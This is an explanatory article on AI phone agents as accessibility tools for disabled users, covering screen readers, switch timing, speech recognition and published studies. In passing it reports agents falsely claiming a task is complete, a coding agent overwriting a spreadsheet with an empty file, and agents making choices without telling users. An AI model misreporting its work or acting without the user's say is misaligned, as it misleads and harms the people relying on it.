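# AI phone agents as accessibility tools: benefits, reliability and confirmation

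## How assistive technology and AI agents operate a phone

A phone agent is a language-model system that carries out a spoken or typed request by operating a phone's apps. It reads the screen, taps, scrolls and types until it judges the task complete or needs the user to step in. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several commercial launches from October 2024, including agents from the Chinese phone makers vivo and Honor. The same kind of system for desktop computers and web browsers is usually called a computer-use agent.

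For most phone owners, an agent saves some tapping. Its help and its mistakes could both matter far more to people who cannot see the screen or cannot touch it reliably. Many of these people already use assistive technology, which means tools that let disabled people use a device, such as screen readers, magnifiers, switches and voice control. Phone agents use much of the same underlying technology, so this section starts with those tools.

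### Screen readers, switches and voice control

A screen reader goes through the elements on a screen one at a time, speaking each one or sending it to a braille display. Android phones come with TalkBack and iPhones with VoiceOver. Both change what touch does. With TalkBack on, a single tap no longer presses a button. According to Google's *Use TalkBack gestures*, swiping right moves to the next item and speaks it, swiping left goes back, and double-tapping activates the last item spoken. The user can double-tap anywhere on the screen, so they don't have to aim. They can also drag a finger around the screen and hear each item it passes over.

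VoiceOver works in nearly the same way, moving from top to bottom and left to right. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* also describes a "screen curtain", which turns the display black while the phone keeps working, so some people operate a phone with no picture on it.

TalkBack users can take shortcuts, such as skipping from one heading or control to the next, or searching the screen for a word. To type, they slide a finger over the on-screen keyboard until they hear the right letter, then lift it, according to Google's *Navigate your device with TalkBack*. Using a phone this way is still slow. *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* (2026) points out that even when an app exposes every element correctly, users may have to go through them one by one, because the screen reader has no information about which elements belong together.

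Switch access serves people who can press a button or two but cannot manage a touchscreen. The phone moves a highlight from item to item, and the user presses the switch when the highlight reaches the right one. According to Google's *Change Switch Access settings*, users can choose how many seconds the highlight rests on each item and whether it moves item by item or row by row. If a screen has 24 items in six rows of four and the highlight rests for one second, reaching the last item takes 24 seconds item by item but only ten row by row. Users can select a spot that no item covers with point scanning. According to Google's *Tips for using Switch Access*, lines sweep across the display and the user stops them at the right height and then at the right horizontal position. A "Previous" switch moves the highlight back, but it does not undo an action already taken.

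Voice control replaces touch with speech. A user of Android's Voice Access says "scroll down" or "tap compose". Google's *Use Voice Access commands* describes two commands that solve most difficulties. "Show numbers" puts a number beside everything that responds to touch, and "show grid" divides the screen into numbered squares so that the user can select anything left unnumbered. In May, Apple (2026) announced a version of Apple's Voice Control that accepts loose descriptions, such as "tap the purple folder".

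### The accessibility tree

Assistive technology and AI agents process a screen differently from a person. A screen reader works from the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements and their labels and roles that an app gives to assistive technology. Every major operating system has its own version. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, lists the separate programming interfaces for Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and iOS.

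Here is an invented example, a simplified tree for one screen of a pharmacy app:

```
Screen
  Button    "Back"
  Heading   "My prescriptions"
  Button    (no label)
  Group
    Text    "Amlodipine 5 mg, 28 tablets"
    Text    "Last ordered 9 November"
    Button  "Reorder"
  Group
    Text    "Amlodipine 10 mg, 28 tablets"
    Text    "Last ordered 2 March"
    Button  "Reorder"
```

A sighted customer sees a small shopping basket in the top corner, but in the accessibility tree it is a button with no label, because the developer forgot to add a description. *Bridging the Gap between Automated Intervention and Actual User Experience* (Huq, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe page where the "favorite" icon has no description, so the screen reader announces it as "unlabeled". The user knows there is a button but not what it does. VoiceOver lets people attach their own label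 to such an item, but they must first find out what it is.

A less obvious problem is that the two "Reorder" buttons have the same label. Someone who swipes through every item hears the drug and strength before each button and knows which one it is, but someone who jumps from control to control hears only "Back", "unlabeled", "Reorder", "Reorder". A Voice Access user who says "tap reorder" has to answer the prompt "Which one?" with a number.

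Apps have other accessibility faults besides missing labels. Huq and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on automated repair and found 22 types of issue, including elements the screen reader cannot reach and content that disappears before the user gets to it. They then watched blind people use four Android apps in 20 sessions and found a further category, apps that give no feedback after an action. Automated checkers miss many such problems. In an earlier comparison that Huq and colleagues cite, two checkers detected 3 of the 39 issue types that blind and low-vision users had reported.

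The problem arises because the accessibility tree is separate from the image on the screen. Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, the reference page for a single element of the tree, notes that the tree need not match the app's internal layout one to one, and that a custom-built component can provide any description of itself. The quality of the tree therefore depends on the developer's work.

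### The agent's loop

Suppose a blind woman who takes amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, tells the agent on her phone, "Reorder my amlodipine and have it sent home."

The agent may ask a question before it starts on this request, and here it has reason to, because the app lists the tablets in two strengths. If it doesn't ask, it opens the pharmacy app and takes an observation, which is a copy of the accessibility tree, a screenshot or both. It uses the observation and the request to make a plan: choose the 5 mg tablets, because she ordered those most recently, then go to the basket, check the address and place the order.

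The agent then takes an action, usually a single one. Here, it taps the first "Reorder". The loop starts again as the agent observes the new screen and works out whether the tap did anything. The list may look the same except for a small "1" on the basket. The agent revises its plan if necessary, opens the basket, and finds an address, a price and a button marked "Place order". It either presses that button or hands over to the user. Finally, it stops and reports what it did.

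An agent can't plan the whole route in advance, because no fixed list of steps covers everything the app might do. Liu and colleagues give the example of ordering a latte, where the app may open on a promotion or on the last screen the user visited, or may load slowly. They describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. The phone and everything behind it are in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, and the state becomes *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Tapping "Reorder" will probably fill the basket, but it may instead bring up a message that the session has expired. The agent receives only an observation that shows part of *s*.

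The last condition matters a great deal in the pharmacy. The woman needs the pharmacy's computers to hold a paid order for the right tablets, but the agent has only the screen to go by. If it mistakes the "1" on the basket for a completed order, it will stop and tell her that her medicine is on its way. Google warns in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the help page for its phone agent, that the agent may confirm that a task is done when it is not. Some designers add a check to the loop. *Coati* (2026), an Android research agent, tests the result of each action, uses the verdict in its next decision and checks the whole task before accepting it as complete.

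### Four ways to see and act

Agents differ in what they observe and in how their actions reach the app. The main routes on Android are the following.

An **accessibility service** is an Android program that the user permits to read other apps' screens and act in them. TalkBack is one, and an agent can be another. *Insight* (Owusu Ansah, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype of the same name, in which the service copies the tree into a structured text format and sends it to a language model. The model replies in a fixed format with words to speak and a list of actions, such as click, scroll or enter text, which the service performs.

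An agent that works this way gets exact names and positions. It sometimes gets more than the user could see, because the tree can include hidden and off-screen elements (*Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, 2026). But the agent also misses anything the tree leaves out. In the pharmacy app, it finds the same nameless button as the woman's screen reader. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) observes that the recorded screens used to train phone agents took their format from the platform, and that some recent agents have moved to images partly because the tree is incomplete. An agent that has only the tree will therefore tend to fail on the screens where a blind person most needs help.

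**Screenshots and simulated touches.** The agent looks at a picture of the screen and picks a point to tap. It can recognise the basket button whether or not it has a label, and it can also work with games, maps and drawn graphics. *OS-Omni* uses screenshots alone for its main results because this method does not depend on developers labelling their apps well. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) notes that models working from images often struggle to locate an element precisely, while models working from the accessibility tree locate it better but lose the layout. If two "Reorder" buttons are a finger's width apart, an agent that taps slightly off target could order the wrong dose. A screenshot also leaves out anything below the edge of the screen until the agent scrolls to it.

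Many designs therefore mix the two. One technique, which Liu and colleagues call set-of-mark, draws numbered tags on the screenshot so that the model can name a number instead of a position, much as Voice Access users do. *Coati* reads the tree when it contains enough labelled elements and turns to the screenshot for games, drawn surfaces and embedded web pages that have no usable tree. It also runs text recognition on individual unlabelled elements, except images. It could therefore miss the nameless button on the pharmacy screen, because the screen has plenty of other labels and the button is a picture.

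**A virtual screen.** The agent can also work in an app that runs on a second, invisible display while the user does something else with the phone. According to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, an assistant installed by the manufacturer requests a session with up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission. The assistant then takes screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text. It can hand control back at any point, for instance so that the user can approve a payment.

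An agent working in a virtual window still sees apps through screenshots, with the same weaknesses. According to Google, its agent can reach only the apps in that window, whereas an accessibility service can read whatever is on the main screen. This limit protects the user, but it also means that if the pharmacy texts a sign-in code and the messaging app is not part of the session, the agent cannot fetch the code. The choice of apps is also narrow. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, counted 114 permitted apps on the stable version of Android in November. When he had the agent order a meal through one of them, it filled the cart and left the payment to him.

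**Functions an app offers directly.** In the last route, the agent calls a function in the app instead of using the screen. The pharmacy's developer could publish a function, say "reorder prescription", that takes a prescription number and an address and returns a result. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) introduces Google's system for this, AppFunctions, with the example of a user who asks for pictures of her cat and gets them from the gallery app without opening it. This route avoids errors caused by mislabelled buttons and misplaced taps. A well-written function can also return an order number, which is much better evidence that the order was placed than a "1" on a basket.

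But the agent can do only what the developer thought to offer, and it receives only what the function returns. If the app's screen shows a notice that the price has gone up, or that the patient should see her doctor before the next refill, the agent won't receive it unless someone included it in the result. McCullough concedes that many interactions have no such function yet, and presents automating the visible interface as the way to cover them.

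### Neighbouring tools

Several other tools also talk to their users about phones and screens, so people can easily confuse the tools' track records with those of phone agents.

Older voice assistants and automation apps follow fixed commands. Liu and colleagues give the example that they can open a browser but can't then go to Amazon and buy something. Apps such as Tasker and Apple's Shortcuts string actions together using if-then rules, but somebody has to write the rules, and a recorded sequence may break when the pharmacy moves a button. Apple's new Voice Control is close to the boundary between these tools and AI agents. It lets users describe things in their own words, but each request in Apple's examples names one thing to tap, and the user still decides what comes next.

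Other tools describe what is in front of the camera. Apple's Magnifier can photograph an energy bill and tell the user how much it is for, but it does not pay the bill. Keverenge (2026) reported in October, in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, that Google's Guided Vision tells blind users what their camera sees and prompts them to pan right or step back for a better view.

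An ordinary chatbot can explain how to reorder a prescription, but the user has to carry out the steps. An instruction such as "press the basket in the top corner" may help a sighted novice but is little use to someone whose screen reader announces the basket as "unlabeled".

When a tool only describes or advises, the user can catch an error before acting on it. If Magnifier misreads a bill, the user may still notice that the total looks odd before paying. An agent acts on the user's behalf, so if it taps the second "Reorder" button instead of the first, the 10 mg tablets go into the basket by mistake and someone has to notice afterwards.

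## The case for phone agents as accessibility tools

A phone agent has to offer something worth the risk of its mistakes. The usual argument that it does so goes like this:

1. Many apps are still hard to use with assistive technology.
2. An agent can take over the difficult steps.
3. Handing them over saves the user time and effort.
4. Disabled people therefore become more independent.

There is good evidence that apps are still hard to use, but weaker evidence that agents help. Most of the evidence for agents comes from small studies of blind people using computers rather than phones, with older, less capable AI models. Whether agents make people more independent depends partly on what independence means.

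### Barriers that appear only in use

Software can easily detect a missing label by scanning the accessibility tree. Many other faults show up only when someone tries to use the app. For example, a button may have a good label but do nothing when a TalkBack user double-taps it.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TaskAudit*, looked for faults that appear during use, on 54 screens from 14 Android apps. Three of the researchers worked through every screen with ordinary touch and with TalkBack, and found a fault in 78 of the 475 interactions they examined, about one in six.

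| Fault | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| The screen reader cannot reach an element that works by touch | A button that swaps departure and destination | 25 |
| The screen reader reaches the element but cannot activate it | A text field that ignores a double-tap | 12 |
| The label does not match what the element does | A search tab with the label "explore" | 9 |
| The app gives no useful feedback after an action | A drop-down menu that opens silently | 11 |
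| The arrangement of elements gets in the way | So many aeroplane icons that the main menu is almost out of reach | 21 |

In 37 of these cases, a TalkBack user could not reach or activate a control. Google's checker, Accessibility Scanner, detected only four of the 78 faults, because it inspects a screen without trying to operate it. A developer can therefore fix everything it lists and still release an app with most of these problems.

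Zhong and colleagues built TaskAudit, a tool that does better by using AI agents as testers. A model looks at a screenshot and lists what a person could do on the screen. Agents then attempt each action through TalkBack, and a model reviews the record of each attempt to decide whether the app was at fault. TaskAudit found 48 of the 78 faults and raised 23 false alarms. Groundhog, an earlier tool that operates every control mechanically, found 20 faults and raised 118 false alarms.

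Following the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, would not remove every difficulty. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which disabled users ran into 36 types of problem, of which the guidelines covered 22. In *Leveraging LLMs for Voice-Based form Filling on the Web*, Piro, Di Fede and colleagues (2026) rank forms among the hardest parts of the web for people who use assistive technology, because careless code can stop a screen reader from interpreting a field or even reaching it.

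The 14 apps are a small sample from an earlier dataset, so the failure rate of one interaction in six may not hold for all apps. The rate also counts every fault equally, regardless of how much it affects the user. If a screen reader can't reach the button that swaps two cities, the user can retype them, but the same fault in the pharmacy app's "Place order" button would prevent the user from completing the order.

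### Which steps an agent can take over

Clutter should be little problem for an agent, because it can receive the whole list of elements at once. Someone using a screen reader has to swipe past dozens of aeroplanes to reach the main menu. With a screenshot, the agent may also be able to work around the other faults in the table, for instance by tapping a button that TalkBack skips or noticing that a menu has opened without being announced.

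One objection is that many agents need the same labels as screen readers. TaskAudit provides some support for this, because its agents work only from TalkBack's output. On 36 screens with no apparent faults, they completed 287 of 299 tasks (96%), although each task involved only one element, such as filling in a field. When a field on a flight-booking form was faulty, an agent double-tapped it, got no response, tried other routes and looped until the software stopped it.

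TaskAudit relies on failures like this one to detect faults. In three cases, an agent found another accessible way to do the task, so TaskAudit missed the fault. An agent's ability to find another route is a weakness in a testing tool, but it would help someone who just wanted to book a flight.

Agents on websites show a similar dependence. The newsletter article *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) reports a test by the accessibility company AudioEye, in which AI agents made 1,560 task attempts on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility problems, agents completed 31% of tasks before repairs and 96% afterwards. The difference is large enough to take seriously, although AudioEye has a commercial interest in the result and the figures are for the worst of the six sites.

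Agents that use screenshots still depend on labels, though less. In *From Struggle to Success*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe AskEase, an assistant for blind computer users that receives both a screenshot and a structured description of the screen. They warn that AskEase is less reliable when elements have no labels, because the model may invent a purpose for them.

Given this objection, agents are likely to help more with tedious steps than with impossible ones. That could still be very useful, because even a well-built app can be slow to use with a screen reader or a switch.

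Small studies suggest that agents help people complete some tasks they otherwise could not. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) had four people, two totally blind and two legally blind, use a browser agent for a week. In follow-up interviews, they gave each person six tasks from two applications that the person had already tried to automate, and compared the agent with a screen reader alone. Participants completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with only the screen reader.

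If all four tried every task both ways, the gap is about four tasks out of 24. More than half of the tasks still failed with the agent. The agent ran on GPT-4 by default, so a current model would probably do better. But half of the tasks contained an ambiguous choice, where even a stronger model could pick something the user didn't want.

Part of the difficulty is finding out what to do, and a tool can help with that without operating the app. AskEase explains each step using keyboard commands, which the user then carries out. Chen and colleagues tested it with 12 blind screen-reader users, aged 21 to 44, who each worked in either Microsoft Word or Excel on features they were unlikely to know. Each person attempted two tasks with AskEase and two with their usual tools, with 20 minutes for each pair. They completed an average of 1.5 tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools.

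When using their usual tools, eight participants used chatbots and three searched for tutorials. They often got instructions written for mouse users. Only two mentioned that they used a screen reader or asked for a non-visual alternative, whereas AskEase already had that information and also had access to the screen. The study is good evidence that blind people benefit from help that fits their situation, but it provides much less evidence that they need a tool to act for them.

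The largest of these studies also tested a system that does less than an agent. *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility* (Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, 2026) compared conversational browsing with screen readers in an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision people. *Participatory Design for Creating Conversational Agents to Improve Web Accessibility* (Costabile, Lanzilotti and colleagues) appears to describe the design of the same experiment, which was then still under way. The system, ConWeb, turns a web page's code into an outline that people can explore by talking. Each participant used both ConWeb and a screen reader, in random order, to find four pieces of information, such as how to book an appointment or pay the waste tax, on the website of the Italian city of Bari.

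*A11y explained* reports that participants had more success and a better experience with the conversational system, though it does not give the size of the difference. Finding out how to pay a tax is also very different from paying it. The result supports using conversation to navigate a complicated site, which an agent would also need to do. Piro and colleagues have since demonstrated ConWeb on web forms, which is closer to an agent's work.

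### Time and effort

The agent's biggest advantage in the follow-up interviews was speed. Peng and colleagues report that tasks took an average of 42 seconds with the agent and 217 seconds with the screen reader, a fivefold difference. That ratio is imprecise because it comes from only four people doing a few tasks each. If the averages include failed attempts, the agent may also seem faster partly because it stopped early and wrongly reported success. A careful user would then use some of the time saved to check the result.

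The comparison on a phone is weaker evidence. In a student project at Arizona State University, Owusu Ansah and colleagues tested their prototype, Insight, against TalkBack. The participants were 11 sighted students who looked away from the phone while using it and received course credit. Each used both tools to turn up the media volume and to find out what was in an Amazon shopping cart. Insight cut the time by 26–29%. With TalkBack, the shopping task took from 75 to nearly 500 seconds.

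Sighted students are presumably beginners with TalkBack, while the ten blind and nearly blind participants in *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* had used screen readers on their phones for 5 to 17 years. Someone with that much practice would probably do both of the students' tasks much faster and might gain little from Insight. Even one of the students preferred TalkBack for the settings task because it was done "just in an instant".

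The students' ratings have the same weakness. The study reports that 92% found Insight easy to use and 8% found TalkBack easy, but these figures can't be exact, since ten people out of 11 is 91%. More importantly, learning a screen reader takes time, and ratings after an hour mainly show which tool is easier to learn at first. That could matter to someone who has recently lost their sight, but the study doesn't show which tool is easier for experienced users. Owusu Ansah and colleagues acknowledge the lack of blind participants and the short test.

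They also cite two earlier systems with larger gains. Blind users reached controls almost four times faster with Savant, an assistant for desktop computers. GPTVoiceTasker, a voice-operated phone agent, improved efficiency by about 35% in a test with 18 people, but it is designed for users who can see the screen.

After each pair of tasks, participants in the AskEase study rated their workload on a seven-point scale. They rated effort 1.4 points lower with AskEase than with their usual tools, and frustration 1.6 points lower. These drops are substantial given that participants still had to press every key themselves. But only half of the participants finished both tasks within the 20 minutes.

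One of the 12, a programmer, provided a comparison between guidance and automation because he gave the Excel tasks to a coding agent when it was his turn to use his normal tools. The agent finished both tasks in under eight minutes, and he never opened Excel. The next fastest person to finish two tasks, with either set of tools, took more than 14 minutes. With AskEase, the programmer completed only one task in the time allowed. However, the coding agent accidentally replaced the spreadsheet with an empty file, and he could continue only after duplicating the file by hand, so someone with less experience might have lost the data.

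Using an agent also takes some work. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 16 blind and low-vision programmers, describes a shift from doing tasks to supervising a machine that does them. Even ordinary conversation with an AI model can be laborious without sight. Pucci, Di Fede and colleagues (2026) worked with 119 blind and visually impaired people and found that they had trouble controlling long answers, refining a request over several attempts and finding things in past chats. The students who tried Insight similarly complained that they could not interrupt it while it summarised a screen.

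To justify its risks, an agent has to save time compared with the best screen reader available, which may not be the one people have now. *Task Mode* describes a browser extension that filters out the parts of each page that are irrelevant to the user's stated task, while keeping the layout intact. With it, six screen-reader users cut their average time from 211 seconds to 102. *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* tested SeeR, a screen reader that lets people move through groups of related elements instead of a single long list. Because tools like these leave every action to the user, they avoid an agent's risk of buying the wrong thing.

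### Three kinds of independence

An agent can save its user time and effort without making them more independent. People use "independence" to mean at least three things: doing a task without another person's help, deciding for oneself, and knowing how to do the task. An agent can improve one of these and make another worse.

The strongest case for phone agents as accessibility tools is that they could reduce users' need for help from other people. Online shops, for example, present much of their information in pictures. *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* reports that screen readers can't interpret a product's style or pattern, so blind shoppers have to ask a sighted person or guess. In the study, 12 Korean adults who were blind or had severe low vision shopped by voice using Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. A person stood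 in for some of the system, so the study is better evidence of what people want from such a tool than of how well one works.

Several participants in the AskEase study said they had often relied on others and wanted to do so less. Four of the 12 said verification codes were a persistent obstacle. If an agent can deal with such obstacles, the woman who needs amlodipine no longer has to wait for a neighbour or tell the neighbour what she takes. An agent can also remove the need for a translator. One participant in Peng and colleagues' study didn't speak Chinese but used a Chinese website by typing commands in Polish, and got replies in Polish.

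An agent can let a blind person shop without anyone's help but still make choices for them. Peng and colleagues give the example of a blind shopper who asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours have the same price, and the agent puts one in the cart without mentioning the others. When the agent acted without asking in cases like this, the people in the follow-up interviews were unaware of the alternatives 95% of the time.

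A sighted helper may also pick a flavour without asking, so the agent is not necessarily worse. But going through the list with a screen reader, though slow, would at least have revealed that there was a choice. *Speaking with My Screen Reader* (2023), which drew on interviews with ten blind and low-vision people, found a similar problem with assistants such as Siri and Alexa. These assistants let people ask for something directly but lack the fine control that blind users need to move around an interface.

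An agent that stops to let users choose saves them less time. Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that pauses when a request leaves a decision open, and compared it with two others in a study of ten blind and low-vision people. Tasks took an average of 129 seconds with Morae, 87 with Operator and 56 with the agent from the earlier field study. Participants made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the earlier agent. All ten preferred Morae, so they evidently thought it was worth the extra time. However, one was happy to let an agent proceed alone and suggested letting users set how often it pauses.

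The fastest agent gave people the least control over decisions, which complicates the original argument that independence comes from saving time.

**Wanting to learn a task** is a reason to choose guidance over automation. A participant in the AskEase study said that after being guided through an operation once, she could learn the logic and solve a similar problem herself. Another had repeatedly installed VS Code, a program for writing software, and given up each time because he found it too hard to get started. He thought an assistant he could question would make learning it less daunting. Both were expressing hopes at the end of a single session, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether anyone could repeat a task later without help.

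Not everyone wants to learn to use every app, and it would be odd to expect blind people to do so. A sighted person who pays an accountant is still independent even if they can't do their own tax return. But that person usually has other options if the accountant is ill, while a blind person whose agent fails may not. Peng and colleagues' interviewees asked for instructions on completing tasks manually, so that they could manage when the automation fell short. Skills can also fade if an agent does everything, which makes its occasional failures harder to cope with.

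An agent can do a task for a user and also teach them to do it themselves. Morae, for example, also answers questions about how to do something by hand. If a user asks how to find recent emails in Gmail, it gives the keyboard shortcuts for the user's screen reader. The woman with the prescription could have her agent place the order this month and ask it to talk her through the app next month.

### The overlay objection

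Some accessibility advocates have a broader worry that agents will give developers an excuse to leave their apps inaccessible. A company might reason that blind customers can ask an agent to use the app for them. The dispute over accessibility overlays is a precedent. Website owners install these programs to repair their sites automatically for each visitor, for example by adding descriptions to images, adjusting the colour contrast or making the page work with a keyboard.

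Chen and colleagues summarise the research on overlays, and much of it is unfavourable. Overlays can interfere with the screen readers people already use, hide barriers without removing them, and give a company the false impression that it has met its obligations. Critics add that a company with an overlay has less reason to keep the underlying site accessible.

The complaint about clashes applies less to phone agents. A phone's owner chooses whether to use an agent and can go back to TalkBack at any time, whereas a website's owner imposes an overlay on every visitor. The agent also doesn't change the app itself. Chen and colleagues defend AskEase on similar grounds, arguing that it works alongside the screen reader and doesn't conceal an app's faults.

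The complaint about responsibility is harder to answer. If agents learn to find the unlabeled basket button in the pharmacy app, blind customers who use agents will stop complaining about it, and the developer may never find out that it needs a label. Customers without an agent will be no better off. They may have an older phone or not want to send pictures of their prescriptions to an AI company. Even the sighted students who tested Insight raised privacy concerns, because it sends the contents of the screen to a remote model.

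Defenders of agents can reply that if agents need good labels, a shop that wants agents to buy from it has a commercial reason to add them, which will also benefit screen-reader users. A participant in the Morae study said that an interface accessible to screen-reader users is probably easier for AI to navigate too. AudioEye's test, with its jump from 31% to 96%, is in effect marketing for this idea.

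The strength of the reply depends on how agents develop. As they get better at working from screenshots, they need labels less, and the incentive to add them weakens. The pharmacy could also publish a flawless "reorder prescription" function for agents and never fix the button, which would make its app easy for an agent to use but leave it as hard as ever for a person with a screen reader.

The distinction between agents and overlays is also starting to become less clear. Hartzer (2026), in *accessiBe Launches AI Accessibility Assistant*, reports that accessiBe added a conversational AI assistant in August to the accessibility widget it sells for websites. Visitors can use the assistant to request adjustments, ask questions and find information. Because the website's owner provides it, it can't be defended on the grounds that visitors are free to choose or reject an agent.

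Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both argue that developers should still make their software accessible, however good assistants become. That seems right, but people can still use agents in the meantime. A blind person who needs her medication this week has no reason to wait for the pharmacy to fix its app. But if an agent orders it for her, the pharmacy should not get credit for an accessible app unless she could also have placed the order without the agent.

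## How needs and risks differ between disabilities

Most of the evidence for agents as accessibility tools comes from blind people, who can usually speak a request clearly but can't see what the agent does with it. People with other disabilities may be able to see what the agent does but have trouble speaking a request clearly. These groups can be compared by their ability to do four things: make a request, follow what the agent does, stop or correct it, and judge the result.

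| Disability | Giving the request | Following what happens | Stepping in | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Usually easy by voice | Depends on spoken updates | Possible if the screen reader can reach the controls | Hard without sight of the screen |
| Motor impairment | Easy by voice, slow by switch | Easy | Often too slow | Easy, though opening other screens to check takes effort |
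| Speech impairment | Unreliable by voice, sometimes slow by text | Easy | A spoken "stop" may fail | Easy |
| Cognitive impairment or dementia | Hard if the person can't put the need into words | Hard if the steps are fast or complicated | Hard if the person doesn't notice a problem | Hard if the person forgets what they asked for |
| Deafness | Easy by text, unpredictable by voice | Easy on screen, hard during a phone call | Easy by touch | Easy if the result is in writing |

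Much of this table is inference, because researchers have tested few agents with anyone but blind people. The table also treats each disability separately, though many people have several. Cerebral palsy or a stroke, for example, can affect both speech and the hands, so a person may be unable to rely on either voice or touch.

### Motor impairment and the time it takes to stop an agent

People who can't use a touchscreen may have the most to gain from an agent, since one sentence can replace a long series of scans. If they can see the screen, they can spot a mistake as soon as it happens, but they may not be able to stop the agent in time.

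Koester and Simpson, in *Performance On The Scanning Wizard ‘Switch’ Test*, timed 17 people who use a single switch in daily life and 10 people without impairments. The switch users took an average of 0.95 seconds to press the switch after a prompt appeared, compared with 0.39 seconds for the others. Pressing and releasing it took the switch users an average of 1.29 seconds, ranging from 0.51 to 2.32.

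In automatic scanning, the highlight must stay on each item long enough for the user to react. *Timing & Optimization (.65 Rule)* gives a rule of thumb for setting this time, which is to divide the person's mean reaction time by 0.65. For the average switch user in the study, that gives about 1.5 seconds per item.

Suppose a man with this reaction time asks for 5 mg tablets and sees the agent tap the "Reorder" button for the 10 mg ones. The agent needs two more taps to order them, one on the basket and one on "Place order". The agent's "Stop" button is the sixth item in the scan.

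| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Press the switch to start the scan | 0.95 |
| Wait while the highlight passes five items | 7.5 |
| Press the switch when "Stop" lights up | 0.95 |
| Total | 9.4 |

Whether 9.4 seconds is quick enough depends on the agent's speed. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents on older people's requests, found that five general-purpose models took an average of 3.6 to 13.1 seconds to choose each action. The fastest model would choose both taps in about 7 seconds, so the man would be too late to stop it. Gemini 3 Flash, which completed the most tasks, took 8 seconds per action, or about 16 for both taps, so he would have more than 6 seconds to spare. Someone who needed 1.8 times as long, like the slowest person in the switch study, would take about 17 seconds and would probably be too late even with Gemini 3 Flash. More switch users will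 be unable to stop agents in time as models get faster.

The calculation is also optimistic because it leaves out the time he needs to notice the mistake. If he misses "Stop" on a screen with 12 items, he has to wait another 18 seconds for it to come round. Google lets users add an extra delay on the first item to get their bearings, which adds to the total. A short interval can cause wrong selections. AbilityNet's *How to use switches to control your device in iOS 18* gives the iPhone's default as half a second per item. At that speed, a man who reacts in 0.95 seconds would select the item after the one he wanted unless he pressed early.

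An agent could avoid most of this delay by putting "Stop" first in the scan or giving it its own switch, so that he could stop the agent in a second or two. It could also pause before any consequential action, but this helps only if the request for approval stays on the screen. *Inclusive Android Apps* describes an Android setting, "Time to take action", that keeps temporary messages visible for longer. It works automatically for the system's own messages and standard components, but developers have to add support for it in custom ones.

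Unintended presses are also a risk, because one could approve a payment. Brain implants that turn attempted movements into clicks show the trade-off between missing intended clicks and registering false ones. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling*, a more sensitive setting raised the share of intended clicks detected from 94.9% to 97.8%. False clicks rose from 1.7 to 6 per hour, although that difference could be due to chance. A false click usually does little harm when someone is spelling a word, but it could make an unwanted purchase if the highlight is on "Place order".

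No published studies appear to have tested phone agents with switch users. The nearest examples are tools that people build around the switches. *This incredible accessibility tool was coded with help from AI* (Walker, 2026) describes software for Ben, who doesn't speak, is quadriplegic and has impaired vision. He uses two switches beside his head to play games, find videos and choose phrases that an AI model predicts. Every screen is designed for two switches, so he doesn't need an agent to operate the software.

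### Speech impairment

For people with dysarthria, the difficulty starts when they give the agent a request. Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which nervous system damage makes speech slurred, slow or unevenly timed. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease that weakens the muscles.

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate is below 5% for typical speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS.

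| Severity | Speakers | Word error rate, best to worst system | Sentences with no errors | Sentences with 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9–7.6% | 87% | 1% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7–31.6% | 43% | 5% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8–68.8% | 10% | 28% |

People with mild dysarthria could probably talk to an agent much as anyone else does. For people with severe dysarthria, only one sentence in ten came through intact. Some errors were also hard to spot because the systems produced fluent English with a different meaning. For example, one system turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost."

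Each row covers only two to four speakers, and newer systems do better. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, trained a public speech recogniser on about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people with speech impairments. In results published in November, its word error rate on a hidden test set was 11.7%, compared with 21.5% for the official baseline. For new speakers whose speech another recogniser transcribed least accurately, the share of wrong characters in new sentences fell from 52% to 31%. With almost a third of the characters still wrong, an agent would misunderstand many of their requests.

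The recogniser did much better on sentences that were in its training data. For new speakers, it got 2.6% of characters wrong in familiar sentences and 6.4% in new ones. Part of this gap is because the familiar sentences were often short commands. The gap still suggests that developers could make a few fixed phrases, such as "stop" or "go back", more reliable than open-ended requests. Alsayegh and Masood's results can't confirm this, because the researchers left out anything shorter than three words, including "stop".

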